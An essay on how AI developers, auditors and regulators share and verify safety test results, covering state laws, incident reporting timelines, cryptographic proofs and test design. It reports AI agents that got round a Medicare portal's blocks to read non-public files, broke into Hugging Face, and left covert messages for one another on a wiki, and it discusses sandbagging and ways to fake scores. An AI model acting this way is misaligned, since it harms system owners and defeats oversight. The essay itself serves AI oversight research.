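The three state laws are very similar in scope and substance except on audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but large developers' duties to have a framework and an audit begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

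Large developers in Illinois will have to send regular summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's emergency management agency. They must also report critical safety incidents to that agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans (2026). Because the law names both recipients, each can expect the other to have the same report.

Latham & Watkins (2026) describes the annual audit by an independent third party as an audit of compliance, with "no analog in California or New York law". The law requiring it also sets rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Such an audit could establish that a developer ran the tests it promised and reported them accurately, but not necessarily that the tests were good.

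California has since passed two laws about auditors. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for *independent verification organisations*, which will assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. In an analysis written before SB 813 passed, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the verification organisations as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum. The SB 813 scheme begins on January 1, 2027.

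Neither law requires developers to disclose test results, but both could affect how much people believe those results. If a regulator suspects an auditor of misreporting failed tests, it might be less suspicious if the auditor were on a register whose standards the regulator trusted. The developer could also see why the regulator was less suspicious.

The European Union's AI Act also makes developers assess and disclose risks, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. For each model that could pose large-scale risks, a developer that signs the code gives the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report, normally by the time it releases the model. The developer also publishes a shortened version if this is needed to assess or reduce the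 risks. It must have independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord creates no legal duties, so a regulator can't use it to demand an auditor's findings. When California's governor signed SB 813, the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks itself. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

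| Rules | Public to everyone | Known privately to an authority | Known only to the developer and perhaps an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework; summary of risk assessments for each released model | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Redacted passages; details behind the summaries |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027 and 2028) | Framework; summaries for released models; some audit results | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | What the auditor sees but doesn't report |
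| EU Code of Practice | Shortened reports, where needed | Detailed model reports; reports of serious incidents | Test data that the report leaves out |
| White House Accord | Whatever the companies choose to publish | Whatever they choose to share | Everything else |

### When two regulators hold separate reports

Suppose two regulators each put the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%, and each would restrict the model if its estimate rose above 40%. The developer tells the first regulator in confidence about an incident that is three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. It tells the second about an independent incident that is equally strong evidence of danger. Each regulator's estimate rises to 25%, so neither acts. If they had compared reports, the two incidents would have multiplied the odds of danger by nine, raising both estimates to 50%, and both regulators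 would have restricted the model.

They would need to exchange more than their estimates. If each told the other only that its estimate was now 25%, they couldn't tell whether they had heard about the same incident or two different ones. The right estimate is 25% if it was the same incident and 50% if there were two. California's annual report could cause a similar problem, because a regulator elsewhere may not be able to tell whether an anonymised incident in the report is one it already knows about.

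Two regulators with the same report may still fail to act on it. Suppose the report is alarming enough that each would restrict the model if it were sure the other would too, but a regulator that acts alone drives the developer's business into the other's territory. With the payoffs used earlier, each must be at least 75% confident that the other will act. If each thinks there is only an even chance that the other received the report, neither acts. To fix this, it would be enough for each regulator to know who else had received the report, and to know that the others knew this too, so the developer wouldn't have to publish it.

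Secrecy also makes it harder to interpret what another regulator does. A regulator that started at 40% would reach 67% after one incident and restrict the model. A second regulator that started at 10% and had no report would see the restriction, but couldn't tell whether the first had learned something alarming or had been more worried from the start.

### Passing reports between governments

Under SB 53, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies, after strongly considering any risks to trade secrets and security. The list of recipients doesn't include other states or foreign governments. The provision doesn't mention the summaries about internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know may see.

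The law also lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. This would save developers from reporting everything twice. But the federal rule doesn't have to require any report to California, so the state might end up knowing less than it does now.

In late 2024, the UK and US national AI institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published joint reports. When two institutes run a test together, each has the results and knows that the other has them. These tests were voluntary, and a joint test doesn't oblige either government to accept the other's view of the risk.

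Regulators can also demand information together. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, 15 US states jointly demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). A joint demand makes it common knowledge among the states that they all want answers. However, OpenAI could still give different states different answers without their knowing, unless they compare what they receive.

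OpenAI said in September that it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide", according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. If those agencies don't talk to one another, only OpenAI, the company they are supposed to oversee, knows what each of them has heard.

### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally got into non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The AI Incident Database lists this as Incident 1707. Emails and text messages that the Australian government later released show, sometimes to the minute, how long a safety-relevant fact took to reach the people who needed it. Because this was an incident rather than a test result, it can't show how a routine evaluation report would pass between a developer and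 a government.

The agent was asked to research public spending on medicine. After the portal repeatedly blocked its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian time, which puts the breach on June 19 instead of June 18.

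| Date in 2026 | Event | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of agent runs | OpenAI |
| September 10, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | Still only OpenAI |
| September 11, 2:12 pm | A daily check of the inbox finds the email | Security staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
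| September 15 | Staff confirm the vulnerability, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (a digital intelligence agency) and take the portal offline | Agency executives and the directorate |
| September 17 | Services Australia briefs the responsible minister's advisers | The minister and her office |
| September 19 | The minister's office tells other offices | The Prime Minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and cybersecurity officials |
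| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | Everyone |

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI itself seems not to have known for about the first 54 days. OpenAI then took 29 days to send an email, and the government took another 14 to tell the public. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that sending the notice to a public mailbox was also unacceptable.

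The email is a real example of the unopened letter in the regulator's inbox. OpenAI had notified the government, but nobody there read the message for almost 36 hours. On September 16, the Signals Directorate asked OpenAI about the breach, and after that each side could be sure that the other knew.

Each side was still unsure what the other would do. On September 18, one of the minister's staff read in the news that OpenAI was disclosing six incidents in other countries, and wanted to know whether it planned to announce this one too. The security chief at Services Australia said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the agency's agreement.

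In mid-September, only part of the government knew about the breach. On September 19, nine days after the email, a ministerial aide asked whether anyone had told the AI Safety Institute. Nobody had, because the agency had treated the breach as a cybersecurity matter. The aide suggested briefing the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

When Albanese announced the breach, he was also unaware of dozens of other cases in which AI agents had got into systems without permission, according to FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026). The affected systems included websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. One intrusion into a dated statistics portal might be a fluke, but dozens suggest a problem with how OpenAI supervises its agents.

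After the announcement, people who agreed on the facts still judged them differently. Services Australia had rated the impact as low, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called it "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive of Australia's "extreme concern". These views are compatible, since Marles was describing the damage and Albanese may have been thinking of what such an agent might do next.

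California's disclosure law, SB 53, would probably not have helped. It defines a critical safety incident as one involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes such harm more likely. Nothing the Australian government has reported about the Medicare breach fits this definition. If the breach had counted, OpenAI would have had to report it by about August 27, two weeks before it emailed Australia, but the report would have gone to California in confidence.

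At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, and would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

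### California's suit against OpenAI

Even a regulator with the power to demand documents may struggle to find out what a developer knows. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. He sued the company on November 16.

The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking California's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. The complaint alleges that the extent of the risk is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

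California says in its complaint against OpenAI that the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. If so, the state knows roughly how many incidents occurred but little more than the public does about what happened in them.

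No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, had published technical and independent reports, and was being singled out for something every major AI developer has experienced. Both sides might be right about how many documents OpenAI has released and still disagree about whether those documents answer the important questions.

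OpenAI set the terms for the independent report, which covered roughly the week of the attack and left out a separate compromise of the company's own infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also describes an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on a German wiki. The research group Nightingale found that the messages stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and inferred that employees had probably noticed the agents and shut them down. OpenAI discussed the episode publicly only after Reuters had reported it, and then said that the industry has no "clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. Without one, outsiders can't tell from a developer's silence whether anything has happened.

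### How much to keep confidential

Confidentiality can prevent an attack. The hole in the Medicare portal stayed open for five days after OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, until staff took the portal offline. A public announcement in that time could have shown others how to get in. The California Legislature gave a similar reason for exempting incident reports from its public records law, saying that publication could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". Publishing test results can create the same danger if they describe how to get past a model's safeguards.

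Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information from a regulator than from the public, since a regulator doesn't compete with the developer. They can still justify redacting a published report, and they may make developers reluctant to let one authority pass a report to another, because every new reader could leak it.

Supporters of confidentiality also argue that developers will be more candid in private, which is plausible if a developer trusts the regulator and mainly fears how customers, journalists or rivals would react. But a developer with a much lower prior than the regulator's may hide a fail because it expects the regulator to overreact, as in Che and Kartik's model. Confidentiality would make that developer more candid only if the regulator also limited how it would use the information.

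The best argument for publication is that a developer or regulator can't always tell who else needs to know. Between August 12 and September 10, OpenAI knew that one of its agents had broken into a government website, while officials in other countries had no reason to check their own websites. Publication also lets outside researchers look for mistakes in the official account. And it gives every regulator the same facts at the same time, which they need to act together.

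It also limits the power that confidentiality gives governments. Albanese announced the Medicare breach the week he was urging the United Nations to regulate AI, and a journalist asked whether he had timed the announcement for that reason. He replied that the government had been establishing the facts. The released documents partly support him, since officials were still investigating in the days before the announcement, but they also show how closely his government was watching the publicity.

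A regulator could often publish some facts early and others later. For example, once the portal was offline, announcing that an AI agent had entered it would probably not have helped anyone repeat the attack, so the Australian government could have announced this while investigators were still checking whether the agent had reached other systems. For evaluation results, a regulator could keep a public list of the confidential reports it receives, giving only the date, developer, model and type of test or incident. Other regulators would then know which reports to ask for and could tell whether two reports were likely to describe the same event.

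## Can cryptography or secure hardware settle whether a reported score is real?

A public list of confidential reports would show regulators which reports exist, but not whether the scores in them are real. Cryptography and secure hardware can make a false score very hard to report, even when the developer, the auditor and the regulator distrust one another. They can also help outsiders check that the model on sale is the one the auditor tested. They can't show that the test was good or that the model is safe. So far, researchers have demonstrated these methods only on short texts or fairly small models.

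The designers of these tools don't discuss priors or common knowledge, so applying those ideas is again an adaptation.

### What each side wants to hide

The obvious way to check a score is for someone else to run the same test on the same model. But the developer won't hand over the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because they are expensive to produce and a thief could use them without any safeguards. The auditor won't hand over its questions because the developer could train the model on them, and questions about hacking or biology may contain dangerous information.

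Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a *mutual privacy problem*, which arises when the developer and the auditor each require something that the other wants to keep private. The developer may not care about the auditor's questions, but it wants to know that the auditor is staying within agreed limits, and watching the auditor work can reveal the questions.

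Evaluators commonly send their questions to the developer's servers. The developer can promise not to record the questions, but the evaluator can't check. For this reason, the makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark test commercial models on a "semi-private" set of questions and withhold the fully private set.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected the official emissions test from details such as steering wheel position. An AI developer would have little need to detect a test this way, because it usually knows when an outside test is taking place and it controls the system throughout.

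However, keeping audit methods secret from the developer can make an audit less effective. After METR's predecessor audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access to the model would give auditors much of the same benefit without making them less independent.

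A neutral intermediary could see both the weights and the questions and report the score, but the three parties would have to agree on whom to trust. Cryptography and secure hardware are attempts to do without an intermediary.

### Commitments

A *commitment* works like a sealed envelope. Before the test, the developer runs the weights through a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the weights, or find a second file with the same fingerprint. If the developer later produces different weights, their fingerprint won't match the published one. The auditor can also commit to its questions and scoring rule, so it can't quietly change them after seeing the score.

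*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the auditor first announces how it will score the model and which scores are acceptable. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so the developer can't tune the model to them.

Commitments take little work because a developer makes one per model, not one per question. But they don't prove that the reported score came from the committed model. A developer could commit to one model, run the test on another and report the second model's answers. To catch this, someone would have to see the committed model and rerun the test on it, which is what the developer wanted to avoid.

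### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the model with the published fingerprint, given the evaluation questions, produces the reported answers or score.

A language model computes its answers through a huge number of additions and multiplications. A checker without the weights can't repeat them, but it can use polynomials to verify them. Suppose it wants to know whether two lists of a million numbers are identical. It can treat each list as the coefficients of a polynomial and compare the values of the two polynomials at one random point. If the lists differ, the polynomials agree at fewer than a million points, so with 2¹²⁴ possible points to choose from, the chance of missing the difference is less than one in 10³¹. Proof systems reduce the model's calculations to checks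 of this kind and disguise the numbers involved.

The random point usually comes from a hash of the developer's own earlier messages, so the developer can't choose a convenient one. Using a hash also means the parties don't all have to be present. Anyone can check the finished proof at any time, and everyone knows that the others can too. Readers can't check an auditor's signed statement this way, so each has to decide separately whether to trust the auditor.

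Producing the proofs used to be impractically slow for large models. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, adapted the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 but timed only individual components. One matrix multiplication took 57 hours on a workstation.

In November 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, a research prototype that they tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, and an ordinary processor can check the proof for a 1,024-token request in about 17 seconds. The developer's commitment takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.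 An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

At these speeds, one GPU would take about two and a half hours to prove the answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each. This would suit a multiple-choice test, because FlashProve's standard proof covers a single token, such as the letter of the chosen answer. It would not suit a test in which an agent spends hours trying to break into a computer, because the transcript would be far longer than the 1,024-token limit and a proof about the model wouldn't show what happened on the computer it attacked.

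*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a rival system that can prove up to 16,384 tokens at once with a 32-billion-parameter model. A 4,096-token proof takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6.4 cents. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Solberg also points out that FlashProve accepts a reply that has been cut short as a valid shorter reply. In a safety test, a developer could use this to remove the harmful end of an answer that began with a refusal.

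A developer can use less computation by proving only some of a model's layers, chosen at random after it has committed to the whole calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tried this on a 70-billion-parameter model, though only in a single run. A developer could forge an answer by tampering with one layer, so an auditor who checks a tenth of the layers has a 10% chance of catching one forgery. If the developer forged 50 answers this way, the auditor would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one.

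Zero-knowledge proofs solve only half of the mutual privacy problem, because the developer runs the model and therefore sees the auditor's questions. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes the same limit in a system for much smaller models. Anyone checking a FlashProve proof also needs the question and the reply, so an auditor can't let the public check its results without publishing its test.

### Secure hardware

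A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a record of the software running inside the enclave. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use enclaves to hide the model from the auditor and the test from the developer.

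1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test.
2. The enclave starts up, creates an encryption key and signs a record of its software. The developer and the auditor check that this is the software they expected and that the chip maker's signature is genuine.
3. The developer encrypts the weights, the auditor encrypts the test, and each sends its file to the enclave.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result. It signs a statement linking that result to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and publishes it in a public log.

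Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Because their enclave had no GPU, it produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Compression also reduced accuracy. The model in the enclave scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model.

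| System | Largest model | Measured speed | Extra cost | Hides weights from auditor | Hides test from developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens per second | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | Yes | No |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 41 to 50 times the computing time | Only for a limited number of proofs | No |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 512 tokens in 131 seconds, added up from separate parts | Not given | Yes | No |
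| Attestable Audits | 8 billion | 1.84 tokens per second | About 48 times the price per token | Yes | Yes |

Schnabl and colleagues expected the extra cost to fall to about five times with enclaves that include a GPU. They noted in 2025 that such enclaves couldn't yet run a model across several GPUs, as a frontier model would require. Enclaves can in principle handle long transcripts, so they may be usable for realistic tests of agents sooner than proofs are.

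### Is the tested model the one on sale?

A true score is of little use if the model tested is not the one sold. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may be tempted to submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more useful one. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* mentions that a developer could also submit a more expensive model to inflate its scores.

Outsiders can use fingerprints to check that customers are getting the tested model. The developer publishes the model's fingerprint, then either attaches a proof to its replies to customers or serves them from an enclave that loads only that model. Proving every reply would take a lot of computation, but outsiders could ask for proofs of a random sample. If 1% of replies came from a different model, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This works only if the developer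 doesn't know in advance which replies outsiders will check.

Developers would also have to change how they run their models. FlashProve proves whole-number calculations with no randomness in word choice, whereas commercial models normally use rounded decimals and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. An honest developer could therefore fail an exact check. Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its own products.

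Even a perfect match would cover only the weights. Companies also use filters, instructions and monitoring to make a product safe, and they can change these without changing the weights. AISI and OpenAI's disagreement about GPT-5.5 concerned safeguards that OpenAI had changed since AISI's test. Fingerprints of the whole system could have shown everyone that the two versions differed, but not whether the new one was safer.

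### What the parties must still trust

A proof or a signed enclave result supports the score claim, and publishing it makes the report claim common knowledge. Neither is much evidence for or against the validity claim. If a model sandbags, the proof will only confirm that it got the misleading score. In the running example, the regulator already assumed the score was true when reaching the 17.4% estimate after a pass, so proving the score would not bring that estimate below the 5% line.

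A zero-knowledge proof also leaves some doubt about the score, mainly because the software may be faulty. FlashProve uses a program called Lean to check the mathematics of its protocol, but does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the code people run all match. A regulator that distrusts Anthropic could write its own checking program, because the protocol is public.

An enclave requires more trust, because whoever holds the chip maker's signing key could sign a result for a test that never took place. A developer that has used the hardware for years may consider this risk negligible, while a regulator may worry that the chip maker owns shares in the developer or answers to a rival government. Researchers have also found several ways to attack enclaves.

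In the earlier example of a signed statement, a regulator with a 50% prior for a pass ended up only 67% sure that the pass was real, and it needed 75% to act. Suppose an enclave replaces the auditor's signature, and the regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that the developer would manage to turn a fail into a signed pass. Its confidence becomes

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40) ≈ 71%

This is still too low. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on hardware from several makers, so each party can choose which signature to trust. If the regulator considers two makers equally risky and their failures independent, the chance that both sign a false pass is 16%, and the regulator's confidence rises to 86%. However, a flaw in either maker's hardware could now leak the weights and the test.

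The parties must also trust whoever wrote the test, which is harder when the questions are secret. A published fingerprint shows which test the model took, but only people who have read the questions can judge their quality. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the regulator has read them, but the developer and regulators in other countries may not have. An auditor could partly address this by publishing its questions after it stops using them. Anyone could then check them against the fingerprint and judge whether the old score was meaningful.

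## What can parties with different priors settle before a test is run?

In the running example, even after a pass that everyone has verified, the regulator still sees a 17.4% chance that the model is dangerous, which is above the 5% limit for deployment. The parties can avoid this deadlock without first agreeing on how dangerous the model is. Before the test, they can work out how accurate it must be to satisfy the most worried of them, and agree on how to score it and what to do after each result. The hardest part is finding out how often the test misses dangerous models, and the leading reporting standards don't require that figure.

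### Evidence that every reader can use

Suppose a developer publishes only its conclusion that the probability of danger is 0.64%. If its prior was 2%, the test cut its odds of danger by about two thirds, which is fairly strong evidence. If its prior was 0.65%, the test barely changed its estimate. A regulator with a prior of 40% should move to 17.4% in the first case and to 39.6% in the second, but it can't tell from the conclusion which case applies.

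The developer could solve this by publishing its prior too. Readers could then divide the posterior odds by the prior odds to get the likelihood ratio, 0.32, and multiply their own odds by it. Publishing the error rates behind the ratio would be better still, because a reader who doubts one of them can replace it. A regulator that thinks the test misses 50% of dangerous models rather than 30% would use a ratio of 0.50 / 0.95 and arrive at 26%.

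Developers will often be unsure of the error rates, but a range can be enough. If the test misses between 15% and 50% of dangerous models, the regulator's probability that a model is dangerous after it passes will be between 9.5% and 26%. Both figures are above the threshold, so the parties don't need to argue about the exact rate. For a set of tests, readers need the probability that a dangerous model would pass all of them, because the tests may miss the same models.

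### How accurate must the test be?

The parties can calculate in advance how rarely dangerous models must pass the test for a pass to bring the regulator's probability of danger below 5%. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and the regulator's prior odds are 2 to 3. A pass must therefore have a likelihood ratio below (1/19) / (2/3), or about 0.079. Because safe models pass 95% of the time, dangerous ones must pass less than 0.079 × 0.95, or 7.5%, of the time. The test in the running example passes 30% of dangerous models, so a pass would not bring the regulator below 5%.

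In general, if *q* is a party's prior for danger, *t* is the highest probability of danger it will accept and *s* is the share of safe models that pass, the miss rate must be below

*s* × *t* / (1 − *t*) × (1 − *q*) / *q*

| Prior for danger | Miss rate must be below |
|---|---|
| 2% | No limit: this party would deploy without a test |
| 10% | 45% |
| 40% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.6% |

A test that satisfies the most worried party also satisfies everyone with a lower prior, as long as they accept the same error rates. Suppose the parties find a test that misses 7% of dangerous models and passes 95% of safe ones. A pass would lower the regulator's probability that the model is dangerous to 4.7%, and a fail would raise the developer's to about 27%. All three parties would then accept deployment after a pass and oppose it after a fail. With the original test, the regulator opposed deployment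 whatever the result.

The parties don't have to reveal their priors. They could require a miss rate below 5%, which is enough for anyone whose prior is 50% or lower. The economist Robert Wilson criticised game theorists for relying on common knowledge of things like one person's probabilities about another, and a fixed target doesn't rely on such knowledge.

One way to get a low miss rate is to make the test so easy that a dangerous model would almost never do badly on it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, gives a hypothetical example about solving laboratory problems. In the example, a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score is only minor evidence that it has that skill, and calls for further testing.

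In the running example, such a test might miss 2% of dangerous models but pass only half of the safe ones. A pass would lower the regulator's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous to 2.6%. A fail would raise the developer's estimate only from 2% to 3.8%, so the parties should agree beforehand that a fail leads to a harder test rather than an immediate ban.

### Finding out how often a test misses danger

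Evaluators can estimate the pass rate of safe models by testing older, weaker models that everybody considers harmless. The pass rate of dangerous models is harder to estimate because there are few existing models that everybody considers dangerous. Evaluators can create some by training models to have a dangerous ability, or a harmless stand-in for one, and perhaps also to hide it. They can then count how many of these models pass the test.

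If the test caught all 39 such models, the evaluators could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 7.5% of models like them, because a test with that miss rate would catch 39 in a row less than 5% of the time. If it missed one, they would need 62 models in total for the same confidence.

The phrase "models like them" matters because if evaluators make 39 variants of one model in the same way, they mostly learn about models made that way. An ability that arises in ordinary training might appear differently from one trained in on purpose, and a future model might hide an ability better than any model evaluators can build today.

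Suppose the test misses 5% of the dangerous models that evaluators built. The regulator thinks that 80% of dangerous models resemble these and that the other 20% would always pass. It therefore expects the test to miss 0.8 × 5% + 20%, or 24%, of dangerous models, and after a pass it still sees a 14% chance that the model is dangerous. For a pass to bring that chance below the line, the regulator would have to think that fewer than about 2.6% of dangerous models would always pass. Better measurements on the built models would barely help, because 20 of the 24 percentage points come from models that would always pass.

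The regulator could reduce its doubts by choosing evaluators to build some of the models, using the methods of hiding that worry it most. The evaluators could mix these with harmless models without telling the auditor which were which. If the auditor's test caught the harmful ones, the regulator would have evidence about the failures it feared, not just those the developer had thought of.

### Scoring rules, responses and forecasts

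A developer that can choose the scoring rule after seeing the data weakens its own evidence. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, varied greatly depending on how cheating was treated. Suppose a developer has three defensible scoring rules and reports a pass if the model passes under any of them. If a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing under each rule, independently of the others, it has a 66% chance of passing under at least one. A reported pass would then lower the regulator's estimate that the model is dangerous only from 40% to about 30%. Real scoring rules would often agree, which would make the effect smaller.

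The version of the test can matter as much as the scoring. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test that OpenAI used on its model o3. In the version OpenAI reported, the model had to pick one correct answer, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. The test's designers later ran the harder version they recommend, in which the model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A regulator that saw only the first comparison might have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1.

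Parties can also agree in advance how they will respond to the results. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer gives the UK and US government institutes a list of five conditions before testing, and says it will move the model to a higher risk tier if at least three are met. The institutes can then check that the developer doesn't change this rule afterwards. Publishing the list would let everyone check, and each party could count on the others knowing it.

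Different priors can make such an agreement easier to sign. With the test that misses 7% of dangerous models, the developer thinks the model has a 93% chance of passing, so it expects to give up little by promising to stop after a fail. The regulator puts the chance of a fail at 40%, so it expects the promise to be valuable. One of them may regret the agreement once the result arrives, which is a good reason to put it in writing before then.

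Reed and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a rigid rule, since the science of evaluation is young. They suggest that developers publish an *indicative* set of results that would suggest a higher risk than expected, without binding themselves to it. A developer could then change its interpretation, but readers would see the change and could ask why. This supports joint action less than a binding promise would, because other parties can't be sure how the developer will respond.

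The parties can also record forecasts. Before the original test, the developer gives a pass a probability of 94% and the regulator gives it 69%. One result is weak evidence of which prior is better. But if they made the same forecasts for 20 comparable models and 18 passed, that outcome would be about ten times as likely under the developer's forecasts as under the regulator's. An observer who had trusted them equally would then strongly favour the developer's forecasts.

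Forecasts of test results can't settle whether models are dangerous, however, because the regulator may suspect that dangerous models pass by sandbagging. The parties would also need to forecast events that reveal danger more directly, such as outside testers getting past the safeguards within a month or a serious incident following the release.

### Decisions that everyone can accept

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) proposes a way to judge decisions when people hold different beliefs. In one example, two friends bet on what a pillow contains and have to cut it open to settle the bet. Each expects to win, but an onlooker who applies any single belief to both of them will find that their winnings and losses cancel out and that they have lost a pillow. The onlooker can therefore call the bet wasteful without knowing who is right.

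Their *belief-neutral* criterion for financial markets applies this reasoning to each person's beliefs and to every weighted average of them. We can adapt it by calling a safety decision belief-neutral if it is acceptable at every probability of danger from the least worried party's estimate to the most worried party's.

| Decision | Developer, auditor and regulator's probabilities of danger | Belief-neutral? |
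|---|---|---|
| Stop after failing the original test | 22%, 61%, 90% | Yes |
| Release fully after passing the original test | 0.6%, 3.4%, 17.4% | No |
| Release to a few customers after passing the original test | 0.6%, 3.4%, 17.4% | Yes, if everyone accepts up to 20% for a limited release |
| Release fully after passing a test that misses 7% | 0.15%, 0.8%, 4.7% | Yes |

With the original test, the parties could at least agree in advance to stop after a fail. They could also look for a smaller step to take after a pass, such as releasing the model to a few customers. If that could do only a quarter of the harm, they might all accept a 20% probability of danger for it, and the regulator's 17.4% would be low enough.

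The criterion gives no answer when the parties' beliefs fall on both sides of the line. It also gives a veto to whoever claims the most extreme belief. A party that claimed a prior of 99% could insist on a test that missed no more than one dangerous model in 2,000, and a company might exaggerate its worries to delay a competitor. Past forecasts would help the others decide whose beliefs to include. The criterion also doesn't help if the parties agree about the probability of danger but disagree about how much danger is acceptable.

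### Procedures for reaching agreement

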